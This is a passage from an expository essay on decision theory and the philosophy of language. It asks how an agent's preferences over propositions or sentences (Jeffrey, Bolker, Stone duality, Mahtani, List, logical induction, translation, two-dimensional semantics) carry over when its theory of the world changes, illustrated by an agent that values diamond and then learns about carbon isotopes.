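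For some algebras, nobody can write the points down like this. Building a complete selection may require infinitely many choices between *A* and "not *A*" with no rule for making them. Holliday notes that guaranteeing these choices can be made requires an assumption that is weaker than the axiom of choice but does not follow from the other standard axioms of set theory.

### Recovering a utility function

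Stone's theorem represents propositions as sets of points, but it doesn't assign utilities to those points. To see when the desirabilities do, consider the algebra of all subsets of the interval from 0 to 1 that have a well-defined length. Two subsets count as the same proposition if they differ only by a *null set*, a set of length zero. A set containing a single number has length zero, so it counts as the impossible proposition. The algebra is therefore atomless. It is also complete, and Bolker's theorem requires both properties.

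Let the probability of a set be its length, and let the interval from *a* to *b* have desirability *a* + *b* − 1. The left half then scores −0.5, the right half 0.5 and the whole interval 0. To find a utility for the number 0.7, take shorter and shorter intervals that begin there. The interval from 0.7 to 0.8 has desirability 0.5, the one from 0.7 to 0.71 has 0.41, and the one from 0.7 to 0.701 has 0.401. The limit is 0.4. The same procedure gives every number *x* a utility of *u*(*x*) = 2*x* − 1, and averaging these utilities over any set *A* of positive length returns its desirability:

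*U*(*A*) = (1 / *P*(*A*)) × ∫ *u*(*x*) d*P*(*x*), taken over *A*.

This is a case of the Radon–Nikodym theorem. Bolker's product *v* = *P* × *U* is zero for any proposition with probability zero. So if *P* and *v* add up over infinite sequences of incompatible propositions as well as finite ones, there is a function *u*, called a density, whose average over each set is that set's *U*.

A state space has therefore returned, along with a utility function, but this function is less definite than the one Savage's agent has. Changing *u*(0.7) from 0.4 to a million would not alter the desirability of any proposition, because no proposition in the algebra concerns 0.7 alone. The non-uniqueness in Bolker's theorem also applies here, so rescaling by 1 + 0.2*U* changes the utility at 0.7 to about 0.37 without changing any preference.

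The points are not unique either. A complete selection from this algebra must contain either "below 0.7" or "above 0.7", since these two propositions leave out only a null set. Stone's construction therefore yields at least two points where the interval has the single number 0.7. Bricker gives a more extreme example, which shows that an algebra does not determine even how many points there are. The algebra that contains only the always-true and never-true propositions can be represented by the empty set and the set of all whole numbers, or equally by the empty set and the set of all real numbers.

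### What the points represent

The sceptic can now say that an agent with probabilities and desirabilities for propositions is mathematically much the same as an agent with a utility function over points. This defeats any defence of Jeffrey's theory that rests only on the absence of a state space, but it doesn't show that the agent's values are really about the points.

Bricker calls a representation *material* if its points are, in some sense, the things the propositions are about. He draws a comparison with arithmetic, where Frege and Russell defined the number two, roughly, as the set of all pairs, which are the things one counts as two. John von Neumann later defined it as a particular set chosen for having the right place in a series. Both definitions preserve the structure of arithmetic, but only Frege and Russell's has any claim to be material. Bricker argues that if a matching structure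 were enough to explain why things have the structure they do, then any two kinds of thing with the same Boolean structure would have it for the same reason, which he finds absurd.

Stone's points are selections of propositions, so they can't be the source of the propositions' subject matter. They also don't have to be physical configurations. In the four-proposition algebra, the point where *D* is true specifies only that there is a new diamond in the vault, and nothing about atoms, a ring or colour. A utility function on these points does not need a diamond detector like AIXI-atomic's, because *D* is already part of the description. AIXI-atomic's trouble came from describing every state in terms of atoms, not from having states.

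Some of Stone's points don't represent ways the universe could be. Bricker considers an infinite list of propositions: the number of molecules in the universe is finite and greater than 1, it is finite and greater than 2, and so on. The propositions in any finite part of the list could all be true together, so Stone's theorem provides a point where the whole list is true. At that point the number of molecules is finite but greater than every whole number. Physicists listing the possible states of the universe would not include such a point.

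Treating the points as mere by-products, however, means giving up an explanation of why propositions have a Boolean structure. Bricker thinks worlds are useful because they provide this explanation. Any two propositions have a conjunction, which would be mysterious as a basic fact. If propositions correspond to sets of worlds, they have a conjunction because any two sets have an intersection. The explanation would be circular if the worlds were themselves built from propositions, as Stone's points are. Bricker concludes, with some hesitation, that both worlds and propositions are basic. Losing the explanation seems to matter little for decision theory, because Jeffrey assumes the algebra from the start and never claimed to explain it.

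### Semantics without worlds

Some theories of meaning do not use complete worlds at all. Demski compares Jeffrey's algebra with *situation semantics*, in which sentences describe limited parts of the world, such as what is happening in a vault. The comparison is rather loose, because Jeffrey's theory needs every disjunction like "it is raining in Paris or it is not" to be true, and on many versions of situation semantics, what happens in the vault does not make that disjunction true.

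*Possibility semantics*, the subject of Holliday's survey, fits better because it can keep classical logic. A *possibility* may settle some questions and leave others open, and another possibility *refines* it by settling everything it settles and perhaps more. Two rules replace the usual ones:

- A possibility makes "not *A*" true if none of its refinements makes *A* true.
- A possibility makes "*A* or *B*" true if each of its refinements has a further refinement that makes *A* true or makes *B* true. Every possibility counts as a refinement of itself.

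For example, a possibility might settle that the stone in the vault is pure carbon-12 or pure carbon-13 without settling which. A complete world can't do this, because a disjunction is true in a complete world only if one of its parts is. There may also be ever more specific possibilities without any complete world. Holliday illustrates this with periods of time, each of which contains shorter ones. We can use periods to say when something happens even if there are no instants.

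The two rules cover every algebra Bolker uses. In any complete Boolean algebra, the propositions other than the impossible one can serve as the possibilities, with the more specific refining the less specific. The sets of possibilities that the two rules allow as propositions then form an algebra with the same structure as the original. *Choice-free Stone duality* (2021) extends this approach to all Boolean algebras without the choice principle behind Stone's points. Mathematicians then have to work with an ordering of possibilities instead of plain sets of points, which the paper calls "a cost, or at least a currency exchange".

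Worlds return only if every possibility has a refinement that cannot be refined further. The propositions of the full algebra then correspond to all the sets of these final refinements, as Lewis and Stalnaker hold. So a defender of Jeffrey can consistently deny that there are any worlds while accepting Stone's theorem as mathematics.

### Does a crisis need points?

An agent that replaces one set of states with another faces a crisis however specific the states are. An agent also faces one if it has desirabilities for the propositions in one algebra and adopts a theory with a different algebra. Its old desirabilities do not apply to the new propositions until something connects the two algebras. A fixed algebra is therefore enough for a crisis, and a defender gains little by proving that the algebra has no points.

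There may be several ways to fit the old algebra into the new one, which complicates the natural reply that the new algebra contains the old one, so that the agent keeps its old propositions and adds to them. Suppose the old algebra has the four members built from *D*. The new physics distinguishes three cases: the vault has a new stone of pure carbon-12, a new stone of pure carbon-13, or no new stone. These cases generate eight propositions. If the agent must preserve "and", "or" and "not", and keep different propositions different, it can identify *D* with any of the eight except the always-true and never-true ones. Suppose also that *D* had probability 0.2, and that the new physics gives a new stone a chance of 0.2 and makes 99 per cent of such stones carbon-12. The six options are then as follows.

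| New proposition identified with *D* | Its probability |
|---|---|
| There is a new stone of either kind | 0.2 |
| There is a new carbon-12 stone | 0.198 |
| There is a new carbon-13 stone | 0.002 |
| There is no new stone | 0.8 |
| There is a new carbon-12 stone or no new stone | 0.998 |
| There is a new carbon-13 stone or no new stone | 0.802 |

The top two rows are the readings of "carbon" that favour plan B and plan A. The other rows are absurd interpretations of what the chemists wanted, but they preserve the old logic equally well. If "carbon" meant only indivisible atoms, *D* would become the proposition that is never true, and the new algebra would no longer contain a separate copy of the old one.

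Someone who accepts independently existing worlds can reply that *D* was a particular set of worlds all along, so at most one row is right. This makes clear what it would be for an old and a new proposition to be the same. But it doesn't explain why the chemists' preference attached to one set of worlds rather than another that differs only in worlds they had never considered.

### Relabelling every proposition at once

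The number of options can grow without limit as the algebra becomes richer, even though each proposition then has more logical relations to constrain it. The propositions an agent can express in finite sentences form a *countable* algebra, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the agent can make any possible proposition more specific, the algebra is also atomless. Holliday notes that all countable atomless Boolean algebras have the same structure.

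It follows that if *A* and *B* are each sometimes true and sometimes false, some relabelling of the whole algebra, called an *automorphism*, takes *A* to *B* and preserves every logical relation. The propositions that imply *A* form a countable atomless algebra with *A* at the top, and those that imply *B* form another with *B* at the top. Since these two algebras have the same structure, we can match them member by member. The same goes for the propositions that imply "not *A*" and those that imply "not *B*". Every proposition is made up of a part inside *A* and a part outside it, so the two matchings together determine where the relabelling sends it.

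For example, suppose the first question in the earlier endless list is whether there is a new diamond in the vault, and the second is whether it is raining. We write each string of answers with 1 for yes and 0 for no. We then change the start of each string once, so that an opening 1 becomes 11, an opening 00 becomes 0, and an opening 01 becomes 10.

An opening 1 becomes 11, and each infinite string turns into exactly one other. "There is a new diamond" becomes "there is a new diamond and it is raining", "there is no new diamond" becomes the negation of that conjunction, and every valid inference remains valid. Hilary Putnam's better-known permutation argument applies a similar remapping to the objects that words refer to.

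Bolker's complete algebras are uncountable, but the interval from 0 to 1 shows that size alone does not help. Suppose we stretch the part from 0 to 0.2 to cover 0 to 0.5, and squeeze the rest into 0.5 to 1. This maps a proposition with probability 0.2 to one with probability 0.5 and preserves all the logical relations between propositions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some Boolean algebras, even complete ones, are *rigid*, which means that the only relabelling that preserves their logical structure is the one that leaves everything where it is. Each proposition in a rigid algebra therefore has a logical position that no other shares. But logical structure alone still doesn't determine what a proposition is about, and an agent might still be able to fit a rigid algebra into a larger one in several ways.

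### How far probabilities and desirabilities help

An agent also assigns each proposition a probability and a desirability. A relabelling that must preserve these numbers as well as the logic is much more constrained. It can't stretch the interval, for instance, because that would turn a probability of 0.2 into one of 0.5.

Sometimes the only relabelling that preserves all the probabilities and desirabilities is the one that changes nothing. In the example where *u*(*x*) = 2*x* − 1, many propositions have probability 0.3, but the interval from 0 to 0.3 has the lowest desirability among them, −0.7, so any such relabelling must leave it in place. The same is true of every other interval that starts at 0, and if all these intervals stay in place, so does every other proposition in the algebra.

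If an agent cares only about diamond, there are more ways to exchange propositions without changing their probabilities or desirabilities. If every way for *D* to be true has desirability 10 and every way for it to be false has −2.5, then *D* is the only proposition with probability 0.2 and desirability 10, so any such exchange leaves it fixed. But one can still exchange "there is a new diamond and a fair coin landed heads" with "there is a new diamond and the coin landed tails".

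These results concern a single algebra in which every proposition already has a desirability. In a crisis, the new physics gives the new propositions probabilities, but the agent is still trying to work out their desirabilities, so only the probabilities can help it find *D*. If the only evidence is the agent's old preferences, even the probabilities are open to question, because the same ranking of the four old propositions would also fit a probability of 0.28 for *D* and a desirability of about 7.1.

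Suppose, though, that the agent knows its old probability for *D* was 0.2. This rules out the four absurd rows of the table, unless the agent is willing to change its mind drastically about how likely a diamond was. It also slightly favours "a new stone of either kind", which has a probability of exactly 0.2, over "a new carbon-12 stone", which has a probability of 0.198. But an agent that preferred the carbon-12 reading could say it had overestimated the chance of a diamond by one per cent, and new theories often lead to larger corrections.

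In a richer algebra, unrelated propositions, such as the proposition that a spinner stops in a marked fifth of its dial, could also have a probability of 0.2. The agent can rule these out by using connections with propositions it can recognize in both theories. A new diamond makes it much more likely that something in the vault will scratch glass, while the spinner's result does not. But such tests hardly separate the two readings of "carbon", since carbon-13 diamond also scratches glass and the readings disagree about only one diamond in a hundred. Plan B consists entirely of these rare stones, so the readings still disagree about which plan is better.

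## What does it cost to value sentences instead?

Two sentences can be true in the same possible worlds even though a sensible person believes one and doubts the other. Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, describes Tom, who has a high credence (degree of belief) that George Orwell is a writer and a low credence that Eric Blair is one. Tom doesn't know that "George Orwell" was Blair's pen name. On a standard account of names, Blair is a writer in every possible world where Orwell is, so both sentences are true in the same set of worlds. If credences attached to sets of worlds, Tom would have both a high and a low credence in the same set.

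Anyone who finds sets of worlds too coarse for this reason can attach beliefs and preferences to sentences, or to something nearly as fine-grained. The words in a sentence also stay the same when the theory of physics changes.

### Orwell, Blair and preference

Mahtani concludes that Tom's attitude is towards the man under a *designator*, a name or description that picks him out, rather than towards the man as such. An attitude is *hyperintensional* if it can distinguish between items that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Mahtani thinks credences are hyperintensional partly because of how people bet. Tom would presumably accept a bet that Orwell is a writer but refuse a bet at the same odds that Blair is.

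Mahtani (2017), in *Philosophy of Language for Decision Theory Part 1*, extends the point to preferences. Suppose Tom would love to have dinner with Orwell but would pay to avoid dinner with Blair, whom he knows only as a dull neighbour. Going is the better option in a decision table with the outcome "dinner with Orwell", and staying at home is better in one with the outcome "dinner with Blair", though both describe the same evening. Mahtani argues that the states, outcomes and actions in a decision table all depend on designators in this way.

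The chemists who wanted diamond were in a similar position. Suppose "there is a diamond in the ring" is true in the same worlds as a long sentence about nuclei with six protons. The chemists wanted the first sentence to be true but had never heard of protons. On a hyperintensional theory, they can want the first without wanting the second, which seems right. But an agent with the chemists' preferences then has no reason to arrange nuclei in any particular way until it connects the two sentences.

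### Can Tom's credences be coherent?

If "Orwell is a writer" and "Blair is a writer" are the same proposition, a credence of 0.8 in one and 0.1 in the other breaks the laws of probability. List (2023), in *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, keeps those laws by changing the worlds. His construction has four steps:

1. Choose a set *L* of sentences, each of which has a negation in *L*.
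2. Say which collections of these sentences are *tenable*, meaning that the agent cannot rule them out. A tenable collection never contains a sentence and its negation, and any part of it is tenable too. The empty collection is tenable. One can also extend any tenable collection until it contains each sentence in *L* or its negation.
3. Treat each of these fully extended collections as a world.
4. Match each sentence with the set of worlds that contain it, and assign probabilities to those sets.

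This is close to Stone's way of making points out of propositions, except that it uses the agent's own sense of what is consistent instead of logic. Tom has four worlds, and he might give probability 0.08 to the one where Orwell and Blair are both writers, 0.72 to the one where only Orwell is, 0.02 to the one where only Blair is, and 0.18 to the one where neither is. This gives him credence 0.8 that Orwell is a writer and 0.1 that Blair is. If he then learns that Orwell is Blair, and this only rules out the two worlds where exactly one of them is a writer, his credence in each sentence becomes 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31.

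The same method lets a mathematician doubt Goldbach's conjecture, which was unproved when List wrote, even if it follows from axioms she accepts. List also wants it to be irrational to have different credences in "Orwell is a writer" and "Orwell is an author", since the equivalence is obvious to anyone who understands the words. But his four conditions don't guarantee this, because an agent can satisfy them all while considering it tenable that Orwell is a writer and not an author. The model therefore shows that hyperintensional credences can be coherent, but we need another account of which ones are reasonable.

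Richard Bradley traces a related puzzle to the way we match sentences with propositions. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether Ann or Bob wins a prize, and we use the name "Lucky" for whoever will in fact win. The chance that Lucky wins seems to be one half, because Ann and Bob each have that chance, but it also seems to be 1, because Lucky is by definition the winner. Bradley replies that the puzzle disappears once we choose which of two sets of worlds the sentence "Lucky will win" corresponds to. One contains the worlds where the person we actually call Lucky wins, and has probability one half. The other contains every world where the person called Lucky *in that world* wins, and has probability 1.

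Bradley writes about the relation between credence and chance, but his diagnosis also fits the isotope example well. As in Stalnaker's treatment of ignorance, an agent may have a definite attitude to each set of worlds and be unsure only which set the sentence "plan B makes more diamond" expresses. On this view the agent doesn't need to value sentences, but someone still has to work out which set each sentence expresses.

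### Choices as programs

Some decision theories start from descriptions and derive the states afterwards. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) observe that real options, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", do not come with a list of states. They treat choices as short computer programs. A *primitive test* is a yes-or-no question about the world, and the agent can combine tests using "and" and "not". If *t* is a test and *a* and *b* are choices, then "if *t* then *a* else *b*" is also a choice, such as "if the stone scratches glass, then keep it, else throw it away".

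Two definitions connect these programs with states:

- A *test interpretation* assigns to each test the set of states where it is true. It is *standard* if "and" corresponds to the overlap of two sets and "not" to everything outside a set.
- A *theory* is a set of tests that the agent takes as axioms. An interpretation *respects* the theory if each of these axioms is true in every state.

The main condition on preferences is *cancellation*. Suppose one list contains "a prize if it rains, else nothing" and "nothing if it rains, else a prize", and another contains "a prize" and "nothing". Whatever the weather, each list yields one prize and one nothing. An agent therefore can't rank every choice on the first list at least as high as its counterpart on the second while ranking one of them strictly higher. The same rule holds for lists of any length, and the lists need to match only under combinations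 of test results that the agent's theory allows.

Blume and colleagues prove that if an agent can compare all its choices and satisfies cancellation, there are states, outcomes, a probability function and a utility function for which it always prefers the choice with higher expected utility. Each state can be a complete combination of answers to the primitive tests, so *n* tests give at most 2ⁿ states. The probabilities and utilities are far from unique. With a single test *t*, if an agent prefers a prize to nothing, and prefers "a prize if *t*" to "a prize if not *t*", any probability for *t* above one half fits its preferences.

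An agent that satisfies cancellation must be indifferent between two choices if its theory makes them equivalent. If its theory includes the axiom that a stone is diamond exactly when it is a certain crystal of six-proton nuclei, the agent must treat a test for one as a test for the other, but without that axiom it can treat them differently. The theorem takes the axioms as given and doesn't determine whether a chemist who learns about protons should add this one.

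### The evidence from framing

Blume and colleagues apply their theory to an experiment that McNeil and others published in 1982. Participants chose between surgery and radiation as a treatment for lung cancer. One group read how many patients out of 100 would survive:

| Patients alive | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| After the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 |

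The other group read how many patients would die. For surgery, the figures were 10 during or just after the operation, 32 by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of the fifth. Only 18 per cent of those who read about survival chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those who read about deaths.

In the theory, "90 of 100 patients live" and "10 of 100 patients die" are separate primitive tests. Someone whose axioms don't link them can prefer surgery under one description and radiation under the other, and still satisfy cancellation and maximize expected utility over his own states. This account of the result is consistent, but there are others. Hardly anyone would deny that 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths, so the participants probably accepted the axiom but failed to use it. Reading about deaths may also have made them pay more attention to the risk of dying during surgery.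 Because different people read the two versions, the experiment shows a difference between groups, not an inconsistency in any one person.

*From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews many similar results from games played for money. People cooperate at different rates in the same game depending on whether the experimenter calls it "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". In another game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Players reject more offers when the button for doing so is labelled "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it is labelled "reducing the proposer's ...". Some experiments also found that people are more generous when they divide money that starts out in the other player's hands, but several others did not.

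Capraro and colleagues conclude that economists should move towards preferences that depend on language. Yet they report that wording often works by changing what people think is morally right. A player who hears "Wall Street game" may conclude that others will be selfish, or that selfishness is acceptable here. If so, the label has changed a belief about the situation, and the player needn't care about the label itself. The experiments are good evidence that predicting people's choices requires knowing how they describe their options. They are weaker evidence that people value sentences, and they don't show that a designer should want a diamond maker to value them.

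### Instructions that leave things open

Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, use sentences to describe both tests and the results of actions. Their basic action is *do*(φ), making the sentence φ true. This usually doesn't determine everything else that happens. If a government makes it true that the minimum wage is $15, some businesses may close or they may all stay open.

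For each state ω and sentence φ, a *selection function* picks one state *c*(ω, φ) where φ is true, which can be thought of as the φ-state closest to ω. Bjorndahl and Halpern derive this function, along with the agent's probabilities and utilities, from the agent's preferences. If the agent is indifferent between an instruction to bring about *X* and an instruction to bring about *X* or *Y*, where *X* and *Y* are each a complete description of a state, then *X* counts as at least as close as *Y*.

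One could give such an agent the instruction *do*(there is a new diamond). If its language also has sentences about isotopes, its selection function might always pick a carbon-12 stone, because that is the ordinary way to make a diamond. The function records how the agent fills in the details the instruction leaves open, but the theorem does not imply anything about whether the chemists intended those details.

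The objects of preference in this theory are also less like sentences than they first appear. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023), which extends the theory to plans with several steps, points out that cancellation makes agents treat logically equivalent sentences alike. An agent can distinguish between two sentences only if their primitive parts allow one to be true without the other. This is enough to separate "Orwell is a writer" from "Blair is a writer", but a sentence then plays the same role as a set of states, each a complete description in the agent's language.

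In *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences*, Piermont and Pivato (2024) consider an agent that can never describe its options completely. "A banana" does not specify how ripe the banana is, and a longer description would still leave something out. The agent is cautious, judging each description by the worst thing that fits it. Its preferences obey two axioms. A more specific description is at least as good as a more general one, because it can rule out bad cases but cannot add any. And if the agent strictly prefers each of two descriptions to a third, it also prefers "one or the other" to the third. Piermont and Pivato construct a set of fully specific outcomes, and a ranking of them, from any preferences that obey these axioms.

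The rule for valuing an incomplete description can matter as much as the decision to value descriptions. Under Jeffrey's averaging rule, "a new diamond" keeps its value of 10 even if a carbon-13 diamond is worth 0, because such diamonds are rare. Under the cautious rule, "a new diamond" is worth no more than a carbon-13 diamond, so its value falls to 0.

All these theorems produce a state space, so starting from descriptions does not avoid one. They also assume the set of descriptions stays the same.

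### What finer distinctions cost

Jeffrey's averaging rule relies on treating equivalent propositions as one. In the isotope example, the rule linked the value of *D*, "there is a new diamond", to the values of its two more specific versions. If *D* and "there is a new carbon-12 diamond or a new carbon-13 diamond" are treated as different sentences, the rule no longer links these values. An agent could value *D* at 10 and each specific sentence at 6, and would then be disappointed to learn which isotope it had, whichever it was.

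A theorist can restore the rule by restricting it to equivalences the agent accepts. The rule then requires the value of *A* to be the average of the values of *B* and *C* only if the agent's theory contains "*A* exactly when *B* or *C*" and "not both *B* and *C*". So in the isotope case, the agent must already have decided whether a carbon-13 stone is a way for *D* to be true.

A preference about a sentence is also easy to satisfy. If the agent wants the words "there is more diamond" to be true in whatever language it uses tomorrow, it can start using "diamond" to mean graphite. This is like putting a picture of diamonds in front of the camera. To fix this, we could have the agent want the sentence to be true *as it now uses the words*. But then it wants what the sentence now expresses, and we again have to ask what that is. Donald Davidson also started from preferences about the truth of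 sentences, and he used them to work out what a speaker's words mean.

It is also unclear when two sentences should count as the same object of preference. Mahtani asks whether "John likes Mary" is the same proposition as "Mary is liked by John", and most people would say that nobody could reasonably want one without the other. But if the objects of preference are strings of words, these two sentences are different objects, as are an English sentence and its French translation. A German chemist in 1850 and an English-speaking physicist today would not share any desires about diamonds. Valuing sentences therefore gives up one of the main advantages of propositions, which is that people with different theories and languages can want the same thing.

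Rules about groups of people have a similar difficulty. The *ex ante Pareto principle* is, roughly, the rule that one should choose a policy if it gives everyone better prospects than the alternative. Suppose one policy gives 10 to the winner of a fair coin toss between Ann and Bob and 0 to the loser, while another gives each of them 4. The toss is better for everyone if we identify the two people as "Ann" and "Bob", because each has an expected payoff of 5. But it is better for one and worse for the other if we identify them as "the winner" and "the loser". Mahtani argues that the principle is incoherent as it stands and suggests a revision. Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that her revision would rule out lotteries as a fair way to allocate things.

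### A ticket with two prices

One might object that an agent with hyperintensional preferences will lose money. Suppose it values a ticket at 10 when the label says "the largest stone in the vault" and at 6 when the label says "the stone in box seven", although these are the same stone. A trader who knows this sells the agent the ticket for 9 under the first label and buys it back for 7 under the second. The agent has lost 2, and the trader can repeat the trade.

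The argument needs the premise that the agent could have worked out, from what it already knew, that there was only one ticket. Without this premise, the trader just has better information. Someone who has seen the result of a horse race can make money from people who haven't, but this doesn't show that the others' preferences are irrational. Tom is in the same position as those people if he doesn't know that Orwell is Blair. Suppose one ticket pays 20 if Orwell is a writer and another pays 20 if Blair is. If Tom's credences are 0.5 and 0.3, the tickets are worth 10 and 6 to him, but he will value them equally once he learns that Orwell is Blair.

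The objection is stronger when the agent knows that the labels refer to the same ticket and still pays different prices. It is then losing money by its own standards, unless it cares about the labels themselves, in which case it is paying for something it likes. The lung cancer experiment nearly meets this condition, since participants needed only subtraction to see that the two descriptions matched.

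The argument gives no guidance on the two plans. A trader could exploit an agent that put different prices on "a diamond of this size" and "a carbon-13 crystal of this size" if a carbon-13 crystal were a diamond. If "carbon" covers only carbon-12, these are different goods and may have different prices. The agent can't use the threat of exploitation to decide whether a carbon-13 crystal is a diamond, because the trader's scheme works only if that question is already settled.

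### Impossible worlds and structured propositions

One option between valuing sentences and valuing sets of possible worlds is to add *impossible worlds*, in which things that could not be true are true. Blume and colleagues do this by dropping the requirement that test interpretations be standard, so a state may make both *t* and "not *t*" true, or neither. If the agent's choices involve only finitely many tests, their theorems still hold with small changes and cover people who can't see every logical consequence of what they believe.

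Impossible worlds help describe what the chemists believed. Suppose having six protons is part of what it is to be carbon. Then no possible world contains a carbon atom that nothing can split, and the chemists' picture of matter corresponds to the empty set of worlds. Jeffrey's theory assigns no desirability to the impossible proposition, so it seems unable to represent what they hoped for. Impossible worlds let us represent the chemists as having definite beliefs and wishes about unsplittable carbon.

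But we have to decide which impossible worlds to include. If we allow every collection of sentences, "it is raining and cold" is true in some worlds where "it is raining" is false, so the agent's attitude to one sentence no longer constrains its attitude to the other. If we allow only a few, we need a reason for the selection. Mahtani finds difficulties with this approach and with several that keep ordinary possible worlds, including David Chalmers's two-dimensional theory.

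*Structured propositions* built from concepts avoid some of the problems with strings. "John likes Mary" and "Mary is liked by John" can express the same concepts in the same roles, and so can a French translation. The propositions about Orwell and Blair differ if Tom has two concepts of the man. But whether "writer" and "author" express one concept or two depends on a theory of concepts, and so does the choice between plan A and plan B.

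### Prices for sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers the most developed way to assign credences to sentences. It starts from a problem in ordinary probability theory, which requires an agent to be at least as confident in what a statement implies as in the statement itself. Suppose a digit far out in the expansion of π is 7. Since this is a mathematical truth, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so the agent must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has calculated the digit.

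Their solution treats credences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents is a credence of 0.5. A slow deductive process proves theorems one after another. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficient method and limited risk can make unlimited profits at its prices. Here *efficient* means that the time needed grows no faster than some polynomial, such as *n*² or *n*³.

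This one condition has many consequences. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, if some efficient method could find a pattern that prices didn't reflect, a trader could use the pattern to make money, so the prices must come to reflect it. If there is no efficient way to predict the distant digits of π, for instance, the price of "the *n*th digit is 7" approaches 10 cents. Logically equivalent sentences may have different prices for a while, but their prices agree in the limit. The condition is a version of the ticket argument for agents with limited time to think. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical, doesn't make decisions and has guarantees only for the long run.

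To test Demski's hopes for logical induction on the two plans, let *q* be "carbon-13 atoms are carbon atoms", and suppose the agent is sure that carbon-12 atoms are carbon atoms. Plan B makes 1.2 times as many atoms as plan A, so plan B is better if *P*(*q*) is above about 0.83 and plan A is better if *P*(*q*) is below that.

If the agent's axioms do not define "carbon" in terms of protons and neutrons, deduction never proves or refutes *q*, so shares in *q* never pay out. Logical inductors keep the prices of such sentences away from 0 and 1, even in the limit. But no proof lets a trader force the price of *q* above or below 0.83. One logical inductor might settle on 0.9 and another on 0.7 without either making a mistake in reasoning, and the first would then choose plan B and the second plan A.

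### When the vocabulary changes

An agent that discovers isotopes also acquires new words. Logical induction assigns probabilities to the sentences of a given formal language. To compare what different agents think possible, List holds the set of sentences fixed. Blume and colleagues leave learning about new tests for later work. In each case, the old sentences keep their values, but new ones have none until something connects them with the old.

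*Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2025) studies such connections for two agents with different languages, or for one agent at two times. In its example, one person describes oil prices in steps of $10 and another in steps of 100 yuan, worth $15. If the second person says the price is between 500 and 700 yuan, that means between $75 and $105, a range the first person cannot express. The *inner translation*, "between $80 and $100", is the most general statement in the first person's language that implies the original. The *outer translation*, "between $70 and $110", is the most specific statement in that language that the original implies.

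They place three conditions on a system of translations. The inner and outer translations must be the best approximations available, the inner one must imply the outer one, and translation must respect "not" as far as both languages cover the same possibilities. For languages that are complete in a technical sense, they prove that a system meets these conditions exactly when there is a *joint state space*, a single set of states in which both languages describe events.

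One example they use to illustrate the theory has the same structure as the isotope case. The old language has only *D* and "not *D*", while the new one distinguishes a new carbon-12 stone, a new carbon-13 stone and no new stone. One acceptable translation is as follows.

| Old sentence | Inner translation | Outer translation |
|---|---|---|
| There is a new diamond | There is a new carbon-12 stone | There is a new stone of either kind |
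| There is no new diamond | There is no new stone | There is no new stone, or there is a carbon-13 one |

This seems a sensible way to be undecided. The joint state space has four states, because a carbon-13 stone can occur with *D* true or with *D* false. With the earlier probabilities for the two kinds of stone, the probability of *D* lies between 0.198 and 0.2, so for most purposes the agent can ignore its doubts. But if it carries out plan B and every stone is carbon-13, the probability of *D* could be anything from 0 to 1.

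The theorem also allows the agent to translate *D* exactly as "there is a new stone of either kind" or exactly as "there is a new carbon-12 stone". Each translation has its own joint state space. Guerdjikova and colleagues show what conditions a translation must meet for the two languages to describe one world, but several incompatible translations meet them.

The old axioms do not settle the choice. They include many of the chemists' beliefs about carbon besides *D*, but the agent cannot keep them all, and whether it prefers plan A, plan B or neither depends on which ones it gives up. Whatever it decides, it still wants the sentence "there is more diamond" to be true.

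## Can a concept say in advance what it would refer to?

The chemists who wanted diamond had never heard of isotopes. But someone could have described the parts of an atom to them and asked which atoms they would call carbon if the description were true. If they had an answer, even one they had never put into words, their concept of carbon already covered the new physics. *Two-dimensional semantics* makes this idea precise by evaluating a sentence relative to two possible worlds instead of one.

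### Two roles for a world

*Diagonal decision theory* (Fusco 2024) starts with a woman at a flea market who points at a picture of the actor Alec Baldwin impersonating Donald Trump and says that he makes her smile. Her uncle thinks the picture shows Trump, whom he believes she admires, so he takes the remark to be true. Her grandfather thinks it shows Juan Trippe, an aviation pioneer she has no feelings about, so he takes it to be false. The truth of the remark depends both on whom "he" refers to and on whether that man makes her smile, and the world determines both.

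We can treat "carbon" in the same way. Consider two worlds with the same physics and the same stone from plan B, which is pure carbon-13. In the *proton world*, chemists sorted their samples by how they reacted, which depends on the number of protons in the nucleus. In the *mass world*, they sorted them by atomic weight, which depends on the total mass of the nucleus. Suppose "carbon" refers to whatever kind underlies the chemists' samples. It then covers every nucleus with six protons in the proton world, but only carbon-12 in the mass world. The sentence "plan B's stone is diamond" has the following truth values.

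| World that determines what "carbon" picks out | Judged in the proton world | Judged in the mass world |
|---|---|---|
| Proton world | True | True |
| Mass world | False | False |

Each row shows whether the claim is true in each of the two worlds when "carbon" keeps the reference it has in one of them. The truth value is the same across a row because the stone has six protons and seven neutrons in both worlds. Each row is an ordinary proposition, and an agent that has examined the stone is certain of one and rejects the other, so neither is what the agent is unsure about.

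The *diagonal proposition* is true at a world if the sentence, with the reference it has in that world, is true there. Its values run from the top left of the table to the bottom right, so it is true in the proton world and false in the mass world. An agent that doesn't know how the chemists sorted their samples might give it a probability of 0.9, and reading a page from their notebooks could change that probability. Logical inductors had no comparable evidence, since no proof would ever settle the probability of "carbon-13 atoms are carbon atoms".

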